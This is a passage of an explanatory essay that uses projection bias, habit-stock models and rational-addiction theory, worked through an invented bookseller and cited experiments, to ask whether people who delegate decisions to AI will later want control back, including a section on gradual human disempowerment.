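# Projection bias and habit formation: predicting whether one will want control back after delegating to AI

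## What changes after a person hands a decision to AI

Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. It matters most for habit-forming behaviour, because repetition changes what people want in ways they have to predict beforehand. Anyone who hands a decision to an AI system and means to take it back later is guessing that they will still want to once they are used to delegating.

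Suppose Ruth owns a small bookshop and decides every Monday evening which titles to order. The months around Christmas are her busiest, so in early October she lets an AI system place the weekly order, planning to do it herself again from February. Economists would call Ruth the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone makes a decision, and who may delegate it. Delegation here means letting an AI system make or largely determine a decision, or do a task, that the principal used to handle. Resuming control means going back to doing it without the AI. Ruth can resume control whenever she likes, since no contract prevents it and she can switch the system off in a minute. But her plan depends on her prediction in October of how much she will want to resume control in February, and that prediction may be wrong.

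A person can correctly predict that she will still like making a decision but overestimate how much. Suppose that ordering by hand takes Ruth an evening, which she values at £30. She expects the pleasure of choosing her own stock to be worth £50 to her in February, so she expects to go back to ordering by hand. If the pleasure turns out to be worth £20, she will keep the AI, even though she would still tell a friend that she likes choosing books.

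### Four things that can change by February

Ruth's taste for the work may change. In October she enjoys her evenings with the publishers' catalogues, but after four months without them, the same evening may seem like a chore. Her unaided skill (how well she does the task without AI) may also slip, because she has not been following the new titles. Her beliefs about the AI's quality will have changed, since she has now seen a season of its orders. External circumstances may also be different if, for example, the assistant who used to help with the catalogues has left or the AI has improved.

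Ruth is not necessarily making a mistake if she then keeps the AI. This is easiest to see when a better system has come out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A programmer who delegated in early 2025 and planned to take the work back a year later had in mind a much weaker tool than the one she would have to give up. She may have been right to stay with the AI even though she had wrongly predicted that she would return.

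Much the same holds if Ruth has learned that the AI orders well. But she can overrate it, because almost anything on the front table sells before Christmas and she sees only the books that the AI ordered. If that is why she stays with the AI in February, she is making a mistake then that is unrelated to her tastes.

If Ruth's skill or taste has changed, any mistake was usually made in October, when she delegated. Suppose she has become slow and out of touch, so that her first few orders would lose money. Keeping the AI may then be sensible, but four months of delegating created that potential loss, and she may not have considered it in October. With taste, a mistake is even harder to identify, because if she no longer cares for the catalogues, keeping the AI gives her what she now wants. One can say only that she agreed to the arrangement on a false assumption, and that with a correct forecast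 she might have delegated for six weeks or kept every fourth order for herself. If she had foreseen the change and delegated anyway, she would have made no mistake.

So someone who learns only that Ruth never went back can infer very little about her forecast. To isolate taste, a researcher would have to ask her in October what sum would make her give up the February order, ask again in February, and make sure that her skill, the AI and her knowledge of the AI had not changed in between. No study appears to have done this with people who have delegated to AI for weeks or months. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of the difficulty is in telling which of the four changes a given result reflects.

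### Habit stock, projection bias and present bias

Economists link past behaviour to present taste through a habit stock, a number that sums up past behaviour and affects how attractive that behaviour is now. It grows with repetition and fades with disuse. In October, Ruth has a large stock for placing the order herself, built up over years of Mondays. Through the winter it fades, while another stock, for leaving the order to the AI, grows from zero. Nobody can measure these stocks directly. Economists use them to represent the observation that what people have been doing affects what they feel like doing.

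A person can forecast her preferences accurately even as her habit stock changes, provided she allows for the change. Projection bias means allowing for too little of it. For example, a hungry shopper buys food that she won't want after dinner. She knows that eating will end her hunger, but shops as though it would end only some of it. Similarly, Ruth is fond of her catalogues in October and imagines that she will still be fond of them in February. She may well accept that she will get used to the AI but underestimate how much, which is why the formal model treats the error as a matter of degree.

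Projection bias can also lead people to underestimate how much they will later want control. People often delegate when they are sick of a task. If Ruth is exhausted in October, she might assume she will feel the same in February and expect never to want the orders back. The direction of the error depends on how she feels about the task when she makes the prediction.

Present bias is a different error, in which a person gives extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits. Suppose February comes and Ruth wants the order back, as she predicted. Taking it back means spending one tedious evening on four months of unread catalogues, while the rewards arrive over the following year. She is tired this Monday, so she leaves it until next Monday, when she is tired again. She correctly predicted how strongly she would want control, though she may not have foreseen that she would put off taking it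 back.

The two errors look the same from outside because the AI keeps placing the orders in either case, but they need different remedies. If Ruth is procrastinating, a subscription that lapses on 1 February would probably be enough, but if she has stopped caring, she would renew it.

### The taste people start from

If people project their present desire for control onto the future, we need to know how much control they want when they delegate. Several experiments address this, and most find that people value deciding for themselves beyond any reward it brings.

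It is hard to show that people value control for its own sake, because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect to do better alone. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found the point at which each subject was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it, then had the same subject put a value on the money at stake under each arrangement. A subject who cared only about money would value the two equally. For the large majority, delegating was worth more money, so they had been giving up earnings to keep the decision.

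*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) used a simpler method with 1,422 people online. The researchers offered each participant a series of choices between two lotteries, adjusting one until the participant had no preference between them. They then asked what the participant would pay to choose between the two themselves instead of having another person choose. Because participants valued the two lotteries equally, choosing between them had no practical value. Even so, 53.8% would pay to choose, offering on average 14% of the lottery's expected value. Another 19.1% would pay nothing either way. The remaining 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, so any general statement about people wanting control needs to account for this large group.

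The average premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a human delegate, so people seem to pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. It is unclear how much they would pay to avoid delegating to an AI, but *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) gives some indication. In its two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants delegated too little to both human and AI agents, even after hearing that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. People's initial preference for control may therefore deter them less from delegating to AI than the older experiments with human delegates would suggest.

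In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) asked people who had delegated to an artificial agent whether they would do so again. Participants played in groups of six. Each began with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; if it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it. In some groups, people played for themselves. In others, each participant either picked one of five ready-made agents or set an agent's rules, and then watched it play. Groups of people reached the target in 66.7% of cases and groups of agents in about 87%. Yet most of those who had used agents said they would rather play themselves if they could play again and delegation were optional. Those who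 had set their agent's rules were less reluctant to delegate again.

This evidence is limited, since there were only 12 groups of people and 23 of agents. The better results also may not have looked better to the individuals concerned. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that payoffs within the delegating groups were very unequal, which may explain why so many people wanted to play for themselves. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a related game, with 460 people in groups of four and a 50% risk of loss, in which delegation had no advantage. With three possible contributions per round, it made no significant difference to how often groups succeeded, and with five it made success less likely. Participants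 who wanted to play again without the agent may have preferred to have control, or may have fairly judged that the agent had served them badly.

The wish for control also depends on how much of the decision the AI takes over and on the task. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three. In successive games, the players had access to an AI that recommended moves, one that commented on their own moves, and one that acted for them. 44% liked the AI that recommended moves best and only 19% the one that acted for them, although access to the latter was the only arrangement that significantly raised the groups' total gains. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use a general-purpose agent for five everyday jobs. The students were content to let it search files or plan a schedule, but they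 wanted it to ask before emailing a professor, and the strength of that wish averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale. Some regretted delegating even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had done something they would not have authorised.

All of this evidence comes from people who had only begun to delegate. The students were new to delegating to agents, and the collective-risk game lasted ten short rounds, far too few for a habit to form. Most of the game's participants wanted to play for themselves next time, but that is weak evidence that people will want control back after a year. It is better evidence of how much someone like Ruth wants control going into October, a preference she may wrongly expect to keep. It may even overstate her preference, because Fernández Domingos and colleagues assigned their participants to delegate, whereas Ruth chose to, and people who choose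 to delegate plausibly care less about control to begin with.

### Why the forecast matters for gradual disempowerment

The stakes are small for one bookseller, but they grow when many people make the same forecast about many decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues held that institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. As AI supplies more of that work and thought, institutions depend less on people. Firms come under pressure to cede decisions to AI, and there is less reason to invest in human skills. People could therefore lose influence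 even if each AI system does what its user asks. Ruth's AI does what she asks, and the loss could come largely from arrangements like hers.

The right to take a decision back from AI lets people undo the arrangement one step at a time if it goes badly, but it protects only those who will use it. If their wish to decide fades while the AI is deciding, they may keep the right but never exercise it. Their forecast of whether they will want control back matters even earlier, because it determines what precautions they take. People who expect to want control back see little need to set an end date or regularly do the task themselves, although they would be most willing to arrange this while they still care about the outcome.

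Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the slide, such as organised resistance, open conflict, and reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom is threatened. The experiments on control premiums lend this objection some support, since many people evidently dislike giving decisions away. How well it answers the worry depends on whether the desire for control lasts after people delegate. If it does, resistance can build as the losses mount. If it fades, resistance will be strongest at the start, when people have given up little, and weakest when they have the most to win back. People may also lose the desire to make their own small decisions but still object, as citizens, to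 how much has been handed over in total. Ruth, for example, might be glad to be rid of the catalogues and still vote for a law that keeps people in charge of hospitals.

When an organisation delegates to AI, the person making the decision must often predict what someone else will want. A director who lets an AI system screen suppliers may have left by the time anyone considers reversing the decision, and her successor may never have screened suppliers by hand. The successor would then have no old habit or skill to return to and would be taking up a new task. Projection bias, strictly defined, is an error about one's own future tastes, so a director who misjudges what her successor will want is making a different error. An organisation can also hand over control without formally changing who decides. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe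 Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off every decision. Those managers may not think they have delegated anything, in which case they would have no reason to ask whether they want control back.

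## Projection bias: the model and a worked example of delegation

The usual way to measure how far Ruth might misjudge her own wishes comes from *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, a 2003 paper by the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin. In their model, a person's utility, meaning how well off she is at a given moment, is u(c, s), where c is what she consumes or does and s is her state. The state covers everything else that affects her tastes, such as her hunger, her mood and what she has grown used to.

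Now suppose that she is in state s′ and has to predict how much she will enjoy c later, when her state will be s. The correct answer is u(c, s). Her forecast, which the model writes as ũ, is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

The first term contains what she will actually feel, and the second contains what she would feel if her state stayed as it is now. The degree of projection bias, α, is the weight she wrongly gives to the second. If α is 0, she forecasts correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes her tastes will not change. For example, a hungry shopper might value a pie at £6 now and at £1 after dinner. If her α is 0.4, she expects to value it after dinner at 0.6 × £1 + 0.4 × £6, which is £3.

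Under this formula, people always predict the direction of the change correctly and misjudge only its size. Loewenstein and colleagues thought almost all the evidence they knew of fitted this pattern. Their one possible exception was noise, which people seem to expect to get used to but which tends to irritate them more over time. If people likewise expected to get used to losing control but minded it more over time, the formula would not describe their mistake.

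The model also assumes that the person knows what her future state will be and misjudges only its effect on her tastes. Ruth would know how used to the AI she will be by February but underestimate how little she will then care for the catalogues. Loewenstein and colleagues say it would make little difference to assume instead that she misjudges how used to it she will become. They were less comfortable with a single α for every kind of state, because someone might predict thirst well and a craving for cocaine badly, or predict hunger well when she is full but not fullness when she is hungry. An α estimated from appetite may therefore be a poor guide to habits.

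### Which mistakes upset a plan

People can be wrong about their future feelings and still do what they planned. In a working-paper version of the article, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) proved that a person with this bias will keep to her plans if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. Their example is a student who starts smoking at college and plans to quit when she graduates. She may badly underestimate what smoking will do to her health and still quit on time, provided she correctly predicts how strongly she will crave cigarettes. If she underestimates the craving, she may keep smoking.

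In the same way, delegating might make Ruth's winter duller than she expects, but this doesn't affect her plan if the winter is equally dull whether or not she places the next order herself. Delegating can change her plan only if it changes the difference between what she gets from deciding and what she gets from leaving the decision to the AI.

Habits change gaps of this kind. In the 2003 article, Loewenstein and colleagues considered a person who spreads a fixed income over several periods. Her satisfaction in each period depends on how far her spending exceeds her habit stock, which then moves part or all of the way towards what she has just spent. Spending more now leaves her less satisfied with any given amount later and makes her want more. Someone who foresees this will spend less at first and more later.

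In an invented example, she has £18,000 to spend over three years and starts with no habit. Each later year's habit stock equals the previous year's spending. If her satisfaction each year is the logarithm of her spending minus her habit stock, her best plan is to spend £2,000, then £5,000, then £11,000. With α at 1, she would plan to spend £6,000 every year.

Loewenstein and colleagues proved that, if she does not begin with a habit so large that she ought to break it, any α above zero leads her to plan to spend her income too early. As the habit grows, she also wants more than she had expected, so when she plans again, she spends more in the current period than she had intended and leaves less for later. They proved this result about replanning only for three periods, though for the kinds of utility function economists normally use. Models in which people foresee their habits correctly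 are the special case where α is 0.

The result about starting too high applies only loosely to delegation, because delegation has no fixed budget to use up. The result about revised plans applies better, since people who underestimate how habit-forming delegation is will later delegate more than they planned, even though nothing unforeseeable has happened.

### Eight weeks of delegation

The figures in this example are invented. Let v be how much better off Ruth would be in a given week, in pounds, if she placed the order herself than if she left it to the AI. Let s be a single habit stock that is 0 when she is not at all used to delegating and approaches 1 as she becomes thoroughly used to it. Suppose that

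v = 10 − 20s

so that v starts at 10 and falls as the habit grows. Each week of delegation moves s a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1, which gives s(next) = 0.8s + 0.2. Each week of ordering by hand shrinks it by a fifth, so that s(next) = 0.8s. This is the rule that Loewenstein and colleagues use for their habit stock, with numbers filled in. Ruth's skill, the quality of the AI and her circumstances all stay the same. When the time comes, she resumes control if v is above zero.

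In early October she plans to delegate for eight weeks. Her α is 0.5, so her forecast for any later week is halfway between the true v for that week and the 10 she feels now.

| Weeks of delegation | Habit stock s | True v | Ruth's October forecast of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −1.8 | 4.1 |
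| 6 | 0.74 | −4.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.83 | −6.6 | 1.7 |

After eight weeks v is −6.6, so she keeps the AI, although in October she had predicted +1.7 and expected to go back. The true value turns negative in week 4, but her forecast never does, however far ahead she looks. Her forecast is halfway between 10, the value in October, and the true future value. Since s cannot exceed 1, the true value cannot fall below −10, so the forecast cannot fall below 0. For February, about 17 weeks after October, she would have predicted +0.2, but the true value would be −9.5.

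The table also shows that Ruth would just barely take the order back after three weeks, but not after four. She cannot foresee this in October. She expects to take it back after either three weeks or eight, so she has no reason to prefer the shorter arrangement.

A smaller bias would do less harm. Her October forecast for week 8 has the wrong sign only if α is above about 0.4. With α at 0.2, she would expect v to turn negative in week 5, only a week later than it actually does.

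### The same mistake in the other direction

In early December Ruth, who is now used to the AI, wonders whether to go back to ordering by hand for the next eight weeks. If she did, s would fall from 0.83 to 0.14 and v would rise back to 7.2. But she forecasts from her present v of −6.6, so she predicts a v of 0.3, halfway between the two. She expects that after two months of effort she would be almost indifferent.

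She also expects v to take eight weeks of ordering by hand to become positive again, when it would take only three. Suppose that a week with the AI is worth the same to her however used to it she is. Then eight weeks of ordering by hand, with v rising from −6.6 in the first week to 6.5 in the last, would leave her £10.70 better off in total than staying with the AI, but she expects them to leave her £21.20 worse off. So even if she considers the whole period rather than just this Monday, she stays with the AI, which is a mistake judged by her own future tastes. Any α above about 0.17 is enough to keep her there, much less than it takes to give her October forecast the wrong sign.

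In October she is too sure that she will want control back, and by December she is too sure that she would not enjoy having it. This makes it harder to learn about the problem by asking people who have delegated for a long time. If they say they would hate to take the work back, they may be right about the first few weeks but wrong about the third month.

### Estimating the bias from data

Subtracting the actual value from both sides of the forecasting formula and rearranging gives

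α = (predicted − actual) / (present − actual)

This is (1.7 + 6.6) / (10 + 6.6) = 0.5 for Ruth's October forecast and (0.3 − 7.2) / (−6.6 − 7.2) = 0.5 for her December forecast.

A researcher needs three numbers to estimate projection bias: how much control people want now, how much they predict they will want later, and how much they actually want later. If people's desire for control hardly changes, the estimate will be unreliable, because calculating it means dividing by the size of that change.

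Studies often lack one of the three numbers needed to calculate α. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people looked at a coffee mug, imagined owning it, and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it. They then received the mug and named the lowest price they would actually accept. The average prediction was $3.73 at Carnegie Mellon University and $3.27 at the University of Pittsburgh, while the average actual prices were $5.40 and $4.56. People did not foresee how attached they would become to the mug within one session. The experimenters did not ask how much people valued the mug before they received it, so α remains unknown.

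Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein measured all three numbers, but for predictions about other people. Loewenstein and colleagues report that owners of a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, and people without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each side for guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. The formula then gives 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. Their task was closer to that of the director who has to guess what her successor will want.

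### Snacks, coats and cars

The best evidence on people's predictions about themselves comes from a study of snack choices, *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees of Amsterdam banks, insurance companies, shops and other workplaces a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The choices were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). Employees chose either straight after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and were promised delivery at one of the same two times of day. There were 50 people in each of the four combinations. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

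| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

People only partly accounted for how hungry they would be the following week. Among those who would get their snack in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

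Some people chose in the same state in which they would eat. If their choices show what people in that state really want, the formula gives an α of 0.42 for full people predicting hunger and 0.31 for hungry people predicting fullness. (The paper's table of changed choices implies 44% where its text implies 42%, which would raise the lower figure to 0.35.) These estimates are only a rough guide because they use percentages from different groups, not one person's utilities, but they suggest that the 0.5 in Ruth's example is somewhat high. With α at 0.35, she would have foreseen in October that she would stop wanting the orders back, but expected it in week 7 instead of week 4.

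Read and van Leeuwen could also separate this error from present bias. They returned a week later and let everyone choose again. Between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit, depending on the group, now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Even people who were equally hungry on both occasions did this, although they had no change in appetite to predict. They wanted to eat more healthily next week than now. The estimates of α avoid this problem because they compare only choices made a week in advance.

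The experimenters varied the time of day rather than hunger itself, so late-afternoon tiredness may account for some of the effect. But tiredness is also temporary, so people would still have been letting a passing state influence a choice for another day.

Outside experiments, researchers have to infer shoppers' forecasts from what they buy. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimated that if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day a customer ordered a cold-weather item, the probability of a return rose by 3.95%. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, but its direction is informative. If customers ordered coats on cold days only for good reasons, such as being reminded that their old one has worn out, they would be no more likely to return them. Present bias does not easily explain the result either, because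 nobody can wear a catalogue coat on the day they order it.

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed records of more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles. A car lasts for years, so one warm afternoon should hardly affect its value to the buyer. The ordinary explanations they considered could not fully account for the pattern.

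Two psychological explanations remained: projection bias and salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out at the moment. If salience is the explanation, a buyer on a sunny day may have a fair idea of how much she would enjoy a convertible in November, but be thinking about driving with the roof down and not about the size of the boot. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using car sales alone.

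*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* gives salience some support. It reports that more air conditioners sold on hot days and fewer dryers on hot, windy ones, while the weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness does not depend on it. On hotter days people also searched less before buying an air conditioner, and the extra purchases were of less efficient models. Hurried or narrowed attention arguably explains those purchases better than projection bias does, because someone who projected today's heat onto the whole summer would expect to run the machine a lot and so have a reason to choose an efficient one.

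The distinction matters for Ruth because a reminder might be enough to correct a lapse of attention. If someone put the spring catalogues on her desk in December and her old interest revived at once, her taste had not really changed. For illness, at least, there is some evidence against the attention account. In a study by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, which Loewenstein and colleagues cite, healthy people estimated the quality of life of people with serious medical conditions as lower than the patients themselves rated it. Thinking about how people adapt brought the estimates closer to the patients' ratings, while exercises meant to broaden attention moved them further away.

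Researchers can also tell projection bias from present bias by looking for cases where they have opposite effects. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone with present bias will save less than she planned whether she is getting richer or poorer, while someone with projection bias will save less than planned as she gets richer and more as she gets poorer. A similar test for delegation would compare people who hand over a task while they enjoy it with people who hand it over when they are sick of it. Projection bias should skew the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions, while present bias would lead both groups to put off taking the task back.

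### From hunger to habit

All of these choices depended on states that pass within hours or days. Growing used to an AI takes weeks or months, and people may not misjudge it in the same way. Loewenstein and colleagues reasoned that if people still misjudge hunger after a lifetime's experience of it, it would be no surprise if they also misjudged changes they have had less chance to learn about. Few people have any experience of wanting a decision back from an AI. But α may well differ between kinds of state, and a slow change may give people time to notice it and revise their plans.

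The direct evidence on slow changes is weaker, as Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) conceded in the first version of their paper. Researchers cannot produce such changes in a laboratory, so they have to rely on what people report about their own well-being. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), nonpatients predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The patients may have adapted more than outsiders imagine, or they may use the scale differently. Later research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite counts against the second explanation, since more precise scales made the gap larger. Another study followed people for a year while they waited for a kidney transplant. Those who received one had predicted a better life than they later reported, and those who did not had predicted a worse one.

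Smoking is a closer parallel to delegation, because the behaviour itself changes what people want. Among American high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% predicted that they might be smoking in five years, and 42% were. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% predicted that they would still be smoking, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. The light smokers' predictions were further off, as one would expect if people who are not yet addicted project their present indifference onto the future. But the heavy smokers, who already knew what craving was like, were also too optimistic, so Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledged that some of the error may come from overconfidence in one's own willpower. Experiments on exercise and social media have since tested forecasts about habits more directly.

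Experience may not help much. In another study the paper describes, participants made offers for an object on a buyer's behalf over five rounds, learning after each whether they had bid too high or too low. They offered owners too little at first and learned to offer more. When the experimenters substituted a new object of similar value, participants started too low again. They had learned the price of one object without learning that owners become attached to things. Someone who has once been surprised by how little she wanted a task back may be just as surprised with the next task.

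People can protect themselves with rules even if their forecasts do not improve. Loewenstein and colleagues take the advice never to shop on an empty stomach as a sign that many people know about the bias in general but still fall for it in the moment. Ruth could decide never to delegate for more than three weeks in a row, but she would need to know how quickly her tastes change to choose three weeks rather than six.

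Cooling-off periods are a similar legal remedy. Some American laws let people cancel certain purchases within a few days, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this counters projection bias because buyers can reconsider once their excitement has worn off. Sellers also have less reason to excite them. In the 2000 version, they favoured compulsory delays before some decisions that are hard to reverse, such as buying a car from a dealer who has excited the customer.

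A few days is too soon to reconsider delegation. After one week with the AI, Ruth's v has fallen only from 10 to 6, so a seven-day right to cancel would lapse while she was still confident that she could go back whenever she liked. Reconsidering after doing the work herself for a while would help her more. If she had to place three orders by hand in December before renewing the AI, v would rise back to 1.5 and she would want to keep ordering by hand.

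A free trial has the opposite effect. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when people grow to like a product, projection bias leads them to buy too little of it, and that a firm may offer a free trial to overcome this. After eight free weeks of the AI, Ruth would want to keep it. But v measures only the difference between ordering by hand and leaving it to the AI, so it can't show whether the trial was good for her. It would fall by the same amount whether she had come to enjoy her free Monday evenings or to find the catalogues a chore. In the first case the trial would have corrected her October forecast to her benefit, but in the second it would have taken away something she used to enjoy.

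## Rational addiction, automatic habits and the handwashing experiment in India

In the worked example, Ruth keeps the AI because her α is 0.5. If it were 0, she would have known in October how she would feel in February, and if she then stayed with the AI, she would have planned to. Fifteen years before the paper on projection bias, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that people foresee how using something now will change what they want later and take this into account. They had in mind heroin and cigarettes, but also work, music, television and religion, so the theory should also cover a habit of delegating.

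### How a foresighted person chooses

The model starts from a stock of past use, S. Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, write its rule of motion as

S(next) = (1 − δ)·S + c

where c is how much the person uses this period and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. Let c be 1 in a week when Ruth delegates and 0 in a week when she orders by hand, and let δ be 0.2. If she keeps delegating, S climbs from 0 towards 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the habit stock s in the worked example. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses nearly the same rule for people's reliance on an AI's advice.

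A larger stock makes further use more attractive to anyone with a habit, whether or not she foresaw this effect. In Becker and Murphy's model, a foresighted person also considers how using something today will change her stock, and so her later well-being. Their "full price" is the market price plus the money value of these later effects.

Suppose that v, the amount by which Ruth prefers ordering by hand, falls because the catalogues become a chore, while the value to her of a week with the AI stays the same. One week of delegating raises s by 0.2. This takes £4 off the value of her next evening with the catalogues, £3.20 off the one after that, and so on, for a total of £20. Now suppose that on one busy Monday in November, ordering by hand would cost her an extra £25 in lost sleep. If she leaves that order to the AI, she saves the £25 but gives up an evening worth £10, so she is £15 better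 off that week. She would delegate if she ignored the effect on her future tastes, but if she foresaw it, she would order by hand, because gaining £15 now would cost her £20 later.

The answer changes if the rush lasts eight weeks. She gains £120 by delegating throughout and loses only £83 later, so she delegates for all eight weeks. The loss is much less than eight times £20 because part of the damage to her interest wears off in weeks when she would not be ordering by hand anyway. Expecting to delegate next week lowers the cost of delegating this week, so economists call present and future use complements.

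For this reason, foresighted people respond to expected changes before they happen. In Becker and Murphy's analysis, people who expect an addictive good to become more expensive should cut back before the price rises, and the longer they have known about the increase, the more they should have cut back. Becker and Murphy identified this early response as a major way to distinguish foresighted habits from myopic ones.

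When the rush ends, Ruth's v is −6.6. She knows it will recover if she goes back to ordering by hand, and that she will be ahead overall within seven weeks, so she goes back. But v would have fallen in the same way if delegation had not spoiled the catalogues for her and she had come to love her free Monday evenings. In that case a foresighted Ruth would delegate in October even without a rush, since she would be ahead after nine weeks, and she would never plan to take the orders back. Becker and Murphy would call delegation a harmful addiction in the first case and a beneficial one in the second.

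Even with a harmful habit, someone with perfect foresight may choose never to go back. In Becker and Murphy's model, people can discount the future however steeply and still count as rational. If Ruth cared little about anything beyond the next month, she would not go through seven weeks of recovery, and she would have known this in October.

A stock can pull on someone without making her use grow, because the full price changes with the stock as well. Becker and Murphy showed that more use now leads to more use later only if

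(σ + 2δ)·a > b

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more unit of use, and b is how fast each further unit of stock becomes more harmful or less beneficial. Impatient people give future harm less weight, and people whose stocks fade quickly face less of it, so both get hooked more easily.

If the pull is strong enough, there is a tipping point above which use keeps growing and below which it dwindles to nothing. A temporary event can push someone past this point permanently. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who takes up heroin under the stress of Vietnam and remains addicted at home, though he would have eventually abstained if he had never gone. They add that most veterans gave up drugs on their return. A Christmas rush might also push some booksellers past the tipping point, and on this theory they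 would have weighed that risk when they delegated.

To refute the view that most smokers are myopic, Becker and Murphy cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. This is good evidence that many smokers care about their health decades from now, but a smoker can take lung cancer seriously and still misjudge how strongly she will crave a cigarette next year. Ruth's October forecast is likewise a prediction of how much she will want something later.

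### Habits without foresight

Economists before Becker and Murphy had mostly assumed myopic habit formation, in which the stock works in the same way but people choose by how they feel that week and ignore how the choice will change their tastes. This amounts to an α of 1. In October a myopic Ruth would predict that in February she will want the orders back exactly as much as she does now. She would resume control as soon as that became the better choice for the current week. After eight weeks, a £7 increase in the AI's weekly price would be enough to make her do so. Three weeks later her v would be positive even without the increase, so a short surcharge could lead her to resume control permanently.

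Cues play a large part in other models. *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) starts from psychological experiments in which researchers repeatedly paired a cue with something people consume, until the cue alone made them value consuming it more. Ruth's cue might be the laptop on the shop counter after closing time on Monday. On a Sunday walk she looks forward to choosing her own stock, but at the counter the next evening she wants only to press the button and go home. Laibson's consumers are otherwise rational and know how cues affect them, so they make some effort to avoid cues and are willing to limit their own future choices.

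Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel went further in 2004. In their model, a cue can put an addict into a "hot" mode, where he takes the drug whatever his preferences are. In his "cold" mode, he chooses sensibly and knows that the hot mode may come. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* (Pennesi, 2020) extends cue-triggered reversals to social and risky choices. If Ruth were like this and understood it, she would predict in October that she will want the orders back on most days but will fail to take them back on Mondays. She might only need to move the job to Tuesday morning at the kitchen table.

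Automatic habits involve even less weighing. The psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal described habits as responses that a familiar setting triggers directly, with little influence from the person's goals at that moment. *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, by Camerer and Li, describes a model that Colin Camerer had developed with Peter Landry and Ryan Webb. In the model, people stay on "autopilot" as long as the habit's reward is reliable. While the AI's books sell about as well as usual, Ruth does not ask herself whether she would rather choose them. Her v could still be 10 and her October forecast of her own tastes could be perfectly accurate, but she would stay with the AI because nothing had prompted her to consult those tastes. A crate of unsellable cookbooks might prompt her to compare the two ways of ordering, perhaps for the first time in months, and she would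 then take the orders back if she still preferred to.

This account fits delegation better when the person still has to act each time. If Ruth opens an app every Monday and approves the AI's list, she is repeating an act in a familiar setting, as people do when they fasten a seat belt. If the AI orders without her, she does nothing on Mondays, and the arrangement continues by default and could outlast any habit.

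### What would tell the theories apart

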